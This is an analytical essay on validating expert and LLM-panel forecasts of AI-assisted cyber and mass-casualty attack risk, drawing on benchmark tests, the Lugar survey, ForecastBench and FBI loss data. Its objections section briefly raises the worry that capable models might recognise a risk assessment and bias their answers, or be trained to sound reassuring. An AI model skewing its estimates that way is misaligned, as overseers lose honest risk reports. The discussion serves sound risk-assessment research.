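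The BountyBench correlations overstate the panels' forecasting skill. Agents repaired 25–90% of the flaws but detected at most 12.5% of them, so a forecaster who predicted the average for each type of task would get a correlation of 0.79. Among results for the same type of task, the panels' correlation was 0.71.

When the researchers then removed the names and descriptions, leaving only numbers, the correlation within each type of task fell to 0.30 on BountyBench, −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. A forecaster who guesses near the average of the visible scores gets a negative correlation, because hiding a high score lowers that average and hiding a low one raises it. Restoring the agents' names brought back most of the accuracy, so the estimates depend on relevant evidence.

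Memorization probably doesn't explain the good results. An early version of Cybench came out before the training cutoffs of GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, but when Lorenz and Fritz asked the two models to recall the scores without any evidence, their average errors were 18.9 and 13.4 points, compared with 4.5 and 4.9 when they had the evidence.

The panelists' ranges were much less reliable than their best guesses. The true value fell inside the range in only 39–80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading the ranges as confidence intervals. A modeller who fitted distributions to them as 90% ranges would make the final risk estimate look far too certain. On CyberGym, the panels' largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than any they had seen, which is the usual situation when estimating the danger of future AI.

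### Three human studies repeated

Lorenz and Fritz also gave LLM panels the questions from three studies of human experts. The first was SaferAI's malware pilot, in which two groups of people differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1 differed from group A, the less cautious group, by 5.0 points. Opus 4.1 differed from group A by 12.8 points and generally gave higher estimates. In SaferAI's own tests, the LLM estimates were closer to those of the more cautious experts. Because the human groups differed so much, LLM panels with very different estimates can each be close to the estimates of some experts.

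In the repeat of the ransomware study, the LLM panels' estimates were close to the human medians for probabilities but not for counts. The table shows the final medians for an AI that solves the hardest tasks, as multiples of the baseline.

| | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 3.0 | 2.7 | 17.5 |
| Attempts per gang | 2.0 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| Product | 6.0 | 4.2 | 79 |

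An analyst who switched from GPT-5.1 to Opus 4.1 would expect about 19 times as many attacks. The written reasons don't help the analyst choose between the models, because both panels mentioned the same limits, such as law enforcement and the capacity of ransomware services, but gave very different numbers.

SaferAI's panel, which ran on another Claude model, gave lower quantities than people did, while Opus 4.1 gave higher ones, so it would be wrong to correct every LLM panel upwards. The size of the gap also depends on which human statistic is used for comparison. GPT-5.1 put the number of gangs at 2.7 times the baseline, which is about half the human experts' first-round mean (5.2 times) but close to their last-round median (3.0 times).

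In the third study, published in 2019, Jonathan Bamber and colleagues asked experts how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. For 2050 under high warming, both LLM panels gave a median of about 65 mm, roughly half the human median of 120 mm. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6.

When Lorenz and Fritz added measurements made after 2018, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11–28%. This shows that an analyst can update an old study with little effort, but the size of the change may not have been sensible. The panel cut its median for 2300 under high warming from 1,178 mm to 941 mm, although the new measurements covered six years at most and did not differ clearly from the earlier trend.

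### An ambiguous ransom

On one ransomware question, both LLM panels' initial estimates were far below those of the human experts. The evidence sheet gave a 30% payment rate among victims and an average payment of $550,000. The question asked for the average ransom across successful attacks, which could mean the average among victims who pay ($550,000) or among all victims (30% of that, or $165,000).

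All the human experts used the first meaning, but four of the five personas in each LLM panel used the second. SaferAI's model separately multiplies the ransom by the 30% chance of payment, so using the second meaning counts that 30% twice and reduces the expected ransom per successful attack from $165,000 to $49,500.

Feedback made the problem worse in the Opus 4.1 panel. After seeing the others' much lower estimates, the one persona that had used the intended meaning lowered its own from $575,000 to $275,000, explaining that it was an outlier. In the GPT-5.1 panel, the persona in the same position kept its answer and suggested that the others were mixing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

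Lorenz and Fritz then reworded the question to say that the victim had paid. In the first round, every persona's estimate for the least capable AI was within 6% of $550,000. For the most capable AI, Opus 4.1's final median was still 1.7 times the human median, so the original wording explained the low starting point but not all of the disagreement.

The researchers found the cause in the models' reasoning traces, the text a model produces before its answer. Opus 4.1's written reasons did not mention the calculation, so reading only those would not have revealed it. Similar misreadings may have gone unnoticed in questions where the LLM and human numbers happened to agree, because researchers have less reason to check those questions. Rewording only the questions on which the panels disagree will also tend to exaggerate their overall agreement.

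### Changing the persona or the model

On the ransomware questions, first-round answers differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points between personas on the same model and 4.8 points between models given the same persona. After the mediator's feedback, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4.

In another test, the researchers replaced the five security specialists with five identical superforecasters. The average estimates for the malware pilot changed by 3.0 points with GPT-5.1 and 1.9 with Opus 4.1, far less than the gap between the two human groups. An analyst with a fixed budget should therefore use several base models before adding more personas. SaferAI's panel used five personas but only one model, so it left out the variation between models, which is the larger source.

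### From test scores to attackers

Lorenz and Fritz treat passing their tests as necessary for an estimator to be reliable, but an estimator that passes could still be wrong about quantities nobody can observe.

Predicting a Cybench score is much easier than predicting how many people would attack. The panel sees 19 other agents' scores on the same exercises, and the answer usually lies among them. To estimate how many people would take up ransomware if AI did the technical work, the panel has only a single baseline and some arguments about criminals. The two base models differed most on these estimates. Good predictions of benchmark scores therefore support using LLM panels for estimates close to known data, but give little support to their estimates of intent.

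Agreement with human experts is also weak evidence of accuracy, because the experts may be wrong. An LLM panel that matched the virologists' forecast for the internet-only group in the Active Site trial would have overestimated the result by a factor of more than four.

A better test would be to have an LLM panel predict the results of such trials before publication. Jackson and colleagues propose comparing risk models with trial results in this way. The test would still assess estimates of capability far more than estimates of intent, because trial participants are not choosing whether to commit a crime.

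### Objections and replies

Jackson and colleagues object that LLM estimates largely reflect what the models learned in training. If security companies' reports exaggerate AI-assisted crime, every simulated panelist's estimates may be inflated in the same way. Using models from different developers only partly solves this, because much of their training text is the same. Human experts read those reports too, but some have also investigated attacks themselves. Jackson and colleagues cite Selby and colleagues, who found that LLM estimates were biased towards well-documented subjects. This bias is a particular problem for estimates about secretive state agencies, because little is published about them.

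Feedback narrows the already narrow spread of answers. Between rounds of the ransomware study, the spread fell by about 60% in the Opus 4.1 panel and by about 25% among the human experts. Lorenz and Fritz recommend measuring uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between base models. This works well against false agreement within one model, but it can't reveal an error that all the models share.

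A third objection is circularity, since language models are estimating the danger of language models. If a model overrates what such systems can do, it will also overrate how much they help a criminal. A developer that trains a model to sound reassuring about AI might unintentionally lower its risk estimates. Jackson and colleagues also worry that more capable models may recognise when they are in a risk assessment and give biased answers. They don't think this rules out LLM panels, but they call for rigorous validation, varied methods and panels that include people. Analysts could also check for favouritism by asking a model the same question about its own developer's AI and about a rival's.

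Policymakers may trust a virologist more than an LLM panel, even if the panel has the better record, because they can question her about her estimate and hold her responsible for it. Supporters can reply that an LLM panel is easier to audit, because anyone with the prompts and access to the model can run it again. But a panel is also cheap to run, so an analyst could run it fifty times and publish the most convenient answer. Fixing the models, prompts and number of runs in advance would prevent that.

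Mixed panels would address several of these objections. LLM panels could produce first estimates for every factor, and human experts could then concentrate on the factors where base models disagree, such as the number of attackers. The experts should write down their own estimates before seeing the LLM panel's, since they may otherwise anchor on the panel's numbers. SaferAI had one expert look for implausible values, which is a weaker check because it would probably miss values that are wrong but plausible.

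### Forecasting accuracy in late 2026

The best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary forecasting questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its public benchmark. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and many concern one-off events. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on those questions for the first time.

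Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the result, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the superforecasters and the latest models had no questions in common, and the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. Dominus (2026) notes in *The Copier Line* that forecasters receive the current market price with each market question, and that none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August reliably beat it. A system can do well by staying close to the price, but a threat modeller has no market price for a hidden group's intentions.

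The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids relying on old human forecasts by giving people and AI systems the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still ranked above every individual AI system. A team of all 274 systems trailed the professionals by 12 points, so adding weaker models to an LLM panel may make it less accurate.

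Some sceptics of language models' forecasting ability have changed their minds. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says the models are close to human performance and notes that AI systems held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament that August. By then, de Neufville was working with a company that makes such systems.

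The leading systems are usually specialised tools that search for news and combine several forecasts. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind. The models in the panels run by SaferAI and by Lorenz and Fritz are older still, so newer models might give better estimates.

Most estimates of AI misuse, however, are conditional. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a test by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier. The experts Alexander consulted thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions.

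Uplift is also a causal question. If police budgets fall in the same year that criminals get better AI, attacks might rise because of the budget cuts, and a correct forecast conditional on better AI would include that rise along with any effect of the AI itself. Researchers at the institute are studying the difference between conditional forecasts and causal effects with a computer strategy game, in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

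People and AI systems also have a poor record of predicting AI progress. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of that year. AI has since solved one. SaferAI's questions avoid part of this difficulty by telling the panel what the attacker's AI can do, but an analyst who wants the risk for a particular year still has to estimate when attackers will have AI that capable.

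## Forecasts of attacks compared with what happened

A forecast of AI progress can turn out wrong within months, but a forecast of a rare attack can take centuries to test. Biosecurity experts put the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI had matched top virologists. Suppose two panels give those figures for every year from now on, and a year passes without an epidemic. The first panel gave that outcome a 99.7% chance and the second gave it 98.5%, so the quiet year favours the first panel by a ratio of only 0.997/0.985, or about 1.012. Ratios from separate years multiply, so reaching ten to one takes a long time:

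ln 10 / ln(0.997/0.985) ≈ 190 quiet years

The risk would also have to stay the same throughout, which nobody expects of a risk that depends on AI. A single epidemic, however, would favour the second panel's forecast by five to one, cancelling out the evidence from about 133 years without one.

Frequent attacks are much easier to learn from than rare ones. In the invented extortion example, gangs succeed 12 times a year without AI and 54 times if AI raises every factor. One year's count would be enough to distinguish 12 from 54, and about two years would usually be enough to distinguish 12 from 18. Similarly, researchers could score Canada's intelligence analysts because the analysts had made more than 1,500 forecasts, mostly about fairly common events. But even a perfect count of attacks doesn't measure uplift.

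### The Lugar survey

Enough time has passed to check the expert forecasts of rare attacks in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005). In late 2004 and early 2005 Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in national security and weapons proliferation. Eighty-five replied, including a former director of the CIA. Lugar polled them only once, without discussion or seed questions, and did not ask for ranges or for the reasons behind a probability, so the outcomes test expert opinion rather than structured elicitation.

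| Event within ten years | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| An attack with a nuclear explosion anywhere in the world | 29.2% | 20% |
| A major biological terrorist attack with numerous deaths | 32.6% | 20% |
| A major chemical weapons terrorist attack with numerous deaths | 30.5% | 15% |
| A terrorist "dirty bomb" that affects a major portion of a city | 39.8% | 40% |

Booker, Baxter and Scouras of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory count no attacks of any of the four kinds since 2005 (*Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, 2024).

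The answer to the chemical question depends on how its wording is read. In August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. Western governments blamed the Syrian government, which denied responsibility. Lugar had asked about a terrorist attack, which usually excludes attacks by governments. If he had asked about any attacker, as he did in the nuclear question, the answer would have been yes. The average Brier score of the four mean forecasts is 0.11 if Ghouta doesn't count and 0.21 if it does. Lugar also didn't define "major", so it is unclear whether the chlorine truck bombs that insurgents in Iraq set off in 2007 would count, since the explosions, not the chlorine, caused most of the deaths.

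Leaving the chemical question aside, how surprising was it that none of the other three attacks happened? If they were independent, the averages imply

0.708 × 0.674 × 0.602 = 0.29

The experts' figures implied a 29% chance of no such attack, so its absence is weak evidence that they were wrong. A sceptic who gave each kind of attack a 1% chance would have put the probability of none at 97%, which makes a decade without one about 3.4 times as likely under the sceptic's figures as under the experts'. Lugar warned that the risks were not independent. If the conditions that make one kind of attack likely also make the others likely, the chance of a decade with none is higher than 29% and the evidence against the experts is even weaker.

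Booker and colleagues call the experts' predictive ability poor, partly because so few of them answered at or near zero. I think that is too harsh, because an event with a 30% chance fails to happen 70% of the time. In an illustrative calculation, they started with the spread of answers and updated it on the absence of attacks. This lowered the average ten-year chance of a nuclear attack only from 29.2% to 23.2%. The absence of attacks did prove the four respondents who had put that chance at 100% wrong.

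The forecasts look worse over a longer period. If the survey's five-year averages for the same three attacks held for each of the three periods from 2005 to 2020, the chance of no attack in those 15 years would be about 12%. But the experts made those forecasts only for the first period.

The survey's best evidence of overestimation is its forecast of how many more countries would acquire nuclear weapons, because a count can be checked against the outcome more directly than a probability of 30% can. On average, the experts expected four more countries to acquire them within ten years and 7.5 within 20. North Korea, which first tested a bomb in 2006, is the only country known to have done so since the survey. Only eight of 77 experts had expected fewer than two new nuclear states in ten years, and only three of 63 had expected fewer than two in 20. The experts may therefore also have overestimated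 the chance of an attack, because more nuclear states would mean more places to steal or buy a bomb.

### How the survey's numbers spread

Lugar wanted more support for controlling dangerous weapons, and he and his staff chose the experts. More than a quarter of them named the disarmament programme he had founded with Sam Nunn, or one of its aims, as the top priority. Nunn himself was a respondent. The choice of experts could have biased the estimates upward, but none of this proves that they were too high.

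The published charts also lack the detail that matters most for rare attacks. Their lowest band above zero extends to 9%, so readers cannot tell an answer of 1% from one of 9%. Lugar's office declined to give researchers the individual answers, citing privacy. About 12% of the answers on attacks fell between 50% and 59%, compared with about 4% in each neighbouring band. Booker and colleagues suspect that many people answered exactly 50%, which can mean "I don't know". If a tenth of a panel answers 50% instead of 10%, the panel's average rises by four percentage points.

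Lugar stated that the survey was not a scientific poll. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that had cited it by mid-2023. Ninety raised no concern about its methods, and another 15 raised concerns but used the results anyway. Only 14 mentioned how widely the answers varied.

Some writers also misreported what the Lugar survey's numbers meant. Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) reprint the passages in the appendix to *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. One paper reported the worldwide risk of a nuclear attack as the risk to the United States. A blog reported probabilities of 30–40% as a 30–40% increase in the likelihood of attack. Lugar had suggested that the combined ten-year risk of all four kinds of attack was as high as 70%, and a news headline gave that figure as the chance of nuclear terrorism alone. SaferAI's researchers have asked readers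 not to base decisions on their exact figures for AI-assisted cyber attack, but the Lugar survey's history suggests that some will do so anyway.

### Forecasts with known outcomes

At least one forecast about AI-assisted attacks has reached its deadline. In December 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether an AI-enabled cyberattack attributed to a state actor would significantly disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before 1 July 2026 (*Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption*, 2025). Sixty-seven people made 327 forecasts. Their combined estimate was 15% in mid-February, down five points since 12 January (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Forecasted Questions*, 2026). It was 4% when the question closed, and the answer was no.

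The shrinking time left could by itself explain the early fall in the forecast. At a constant daily risk, a 20% chance with 170 days left becomes 16% with 135 days left. By the last day, the remaining risk should have been close to zero. The final 4% may include forecasts that people had stopped updating, or an allowance for an attack that had happened but was not yet public.

A single "no" is only 1.2 times as likely under a forecast of 4% as under one of 20%, so it only slightly favours the lower forecast. It also reflects only what was publicly reported. A two-hour outage or a loss of more than $1 million could meet the low threshold for disruption, but a government, security company or similar body also had to attribute the attack to a state, and credible reports had to describe a substantial role for AI. An attack would not have counted if defenders blocked it or if its victims never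 discovered AI's role.

Of the 172 questions in the XPT, the 2022 forecasting tournament, 38 now have answers, including some on bioweapons, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups were no more accurate than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but not clearly more accurate than extending the trend.

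The no-change rule scores well on rare events because it is nearly always right, and errors in very small probabilities barely affect Brier scores. The rule is still useless for deciding how much to spend on defence, since it implies an expected loss of zero until the first attack.

The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run estimates to trust, but it found almost no correlation between accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. Participants may have been too similar in accuracy for a correlation to show. Four months of discussion had also barely changed the views of specialists or superforecasters, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

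The XPT's clearest error was about AI. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and experts had given 24.6%. Forecasters also underestimated AI's hacking ability in a survey described by the research group Epoch AI, although half of the 421 respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. When they answered, the best score on Cybench, a hacking test, was 35%. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 62%, and the actual figure was 82%. Some had assumed that developers would avoid publishing high scores because of the scrutiny they would attract.

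An analyst who had used the 62% to choose a capability level in SaferAI's models would have assumed too weak an AI for the end of 2025, even if the experts had estimated the risk at each level perfectly. Experts also expected AI to pass the virology test years later than it did, but they overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory, so raising every estimate to allow for fast progress would not be a good correction.

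### Cybercrime losses in 2026

A larger test is due in 2027, when the FBI should publish its figures for cybercrime in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June in which experts forecast the losses that victims would report to the FBI. The table shows the median forecasts.

| Year | If AI progress is slow to 2030 | If AI progress is rapid to 2030 |
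|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Victims reported $20.877 billion in losses for 2025, up 26% from the year before (SecurityWeek, 2026). If losses grew by another 26%, the 2026 total would be about $26 billion. The experts' forecasts have to be more accurate than this extension of the trend.

The comparison will be less clear than it looks because both forecasts for 2026 depend on how far AI progresses by 2030, so nobody will know next year which one applies. If the total is $28 billion, supporters of either forecast could say the result was close. A total of $40 billion would be more informative because it would be well above both medians. An unconditional forecast for 2026 with a range would have been easier to score.

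The FBI's total is also a poor measure of most of the attacks in the cyber models. Investment fraud accounts for $8.6 billion of the 2025 losses, according to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Security Point Break (2026) puts reported ransomware losses at $32.3 million from more than 3,600 complaints, or about $9,000 each. The FBI cautions that victims often leave out downtime, lost business and the cost of repairs. A tenfold increase in reported ransomware losses would add less than 2% to the total.

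Many victims never contact the FBI, and most live in other countries. *Tracking the unseen* (Doyle and Moschetta, 2026) compares the $16 billion in losses reported to the FBI for 2024 with an estimate that scammers stole more than $442 billion worldwide in 2024–25. It also describes a cyber attack that released water from a Norwegian dam for several hours, which Norway interpreted as intimidation by a hostile state or its sympathisers. Such an attack may cause almost no financial loss, and espionage victims may not know they have anything to report.

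Reporting habits can also change. Complaints rose by about 17% in 2025, while the average loss per complaint rose by only 7%. The increase in complaints could reflect more crime or a larger share of victims reporting it.

The FBI has begun to count AI-related cases, but the counts still don't measure uplift. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports $893 million in losses from these cases for 2025, a figure the FBI thinks may be too low. Victims often cannot tell whether a person or a machine wrote a message. Even when AI wrote it, the criminal might have succeeded without AI.

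### Checks that do not require an attack

According to Jackson and colleagues, nobody can show that a risk model is valid without comparing it with outcomes, but the point of modelling a catastrophe is to avoid waiting for one. Analysts can use several partial checks instead.

| Check | Errors it can detect | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term proxies: score the experts on related events that occur soon | Poor forecasts of AI progress or common crimes | Errors about events unlike the proxies |
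| Backtesting: run the model for a past period and compare it with the records | A total that is far too high or low | Wrong factors that cancel out; changes since that period |
| Consistency checks: compare answers that constrain each other | Contradictions and misread questions | A coherent view that is wrong |
| Repeat panels: ask a new panel, or the same one later | Results that depend on who took part | Mistakes that every panel shares |

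Backtesting works best for frequent crimes. An analyst could give SaferAI's ransomware model only the information available at the end of 2023, then compare its estimate for 2024 with police records. People are poor subjects for this test because they already know roughly what happened, and a language model's training data may include it. Sources also give different damage figures, so a risk model could pass against one database and fail against another.

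A model can also predict the right number of successful attacks from the wrong inputs. In the invented example, the 12 successes came from 200 gangs with a 2% success rate. A model with 100 gangs and a 4% success rate also gives 12, so records of successful attacks cannot distinguish the two. If AI then raises the success rate to 8%, the first model predicts 48 successes and the second 24. Comparing each factor with its own records would expose the difference, but gangs are one of the hardest things to count.

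In the Lugar survey, the experts' average estimate of the risk of a chemical attack was 20.1% over five years and 30.5% over ten. If the risk stays constant, the five-year figure implies 36% over ten years. Booker and colleagues see gaps like this as a sign that the experts underestimated the longer period. Disagreement alone can also produce such a gap, even if each expert's answers are consistent. If half of a panel says 0% for five years and the other half says 40%, the average is 20%. Consistent answers for ten years would be 0% and 64%, which average 32% instead of 36%. The medians are more suspicious, because they were 15% for both periods. Only the individual answers could show whether some experts misread the question or someone made a copying error.

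Jackson and colleagues also recommend sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst changes one input at a time to see how much the result changes. If doubling the number of gangs reverses the ranking of two safeguards, that number deserves more research. An error in the number matters less if doubling it makes no difference. Sensitivity analysis can identify which expert estimates need to be accurate, but it doesn't test their accuracy.

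Repeating an elicitation with different experts can show how much an estimate depends on who is asked, as it did with the two groups in SaferAI's malware pilot. Asking the same panel every year can also test its calibration. Well-calibrated experts cannot expect to revise their estimates upwards, because their current estimates should already reflect whatever they expect to learn. A single increase may be a response to surprising news, but five in a row suggest that the panel reacts too slowly, even if no attack has occurred.

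Analysts can combine these checks with a list of the assumptions behind each number. For example, a panel might assume that criminals cannot run the best models on their own computers. If someone releases one that they can run, the analyst should ask for new estimates immediately instead of waiting for the next annual review. Jackson and colleagues report general agreement at their workshop that changes in the evidence should trigger updates.

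### Warnings that prevent attacks

A forecast can also look wrong because people acted on it. Suppose a panel expects 40 attempts a year at a certain kind of attack, each with a 10% chance of success. The government responds with defences that cut the chance to 1%. Expected successes fall from 4 to 0.4, and the chance of a year with none rises to 67%. A critic who counts only successes will conclude that the panel exaggerated.

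Failed attempts can help settle the argument. If investigators find 38 of them, the panel's estimate of intent was about right and the defences probably worked. If they find two, the panel may have overestimated intent, but the defences may also have discouraged people from trying. If a forecasting question doesn't count blocked attacks, as the RAND Forecasting Initiative's didn't, its result would be the same in all of these cases as if nobody had been interested.

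The panel can prepare for this by forecasting the response too. Suppose it gives a 20% chance of a successful attack without new defences, a 2% chance with them, and a 75% chance that the government adopts them. Its overall forecast is then 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 20%, or 6.5%. An analyst should score the 6.5% against what happens. If the government adopts the defences, the analyst can also score the 2%, but not the 20%. Some forecasters in the June 2026 survey reasoned similarly, expecting smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could cause a global catastrophe.

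The same reasoning can also excuse a bad forecast, because anyone can claim that the warning prevented the attacks. Before 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting software that stored years as two digits, and few serious failures followed. Programmers said their work had prevented serious failures. Sceptics replied that countries that had done much less, such as Italy, also had few.

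Comparing places with and without a defence is a reasonable test for software faults, which, unlike attackers, do not move to easier targets. If gangs switch from a protected state to its unprotected neighbour, the difference in attacks between the two will exaggerate how many the defence prevented.
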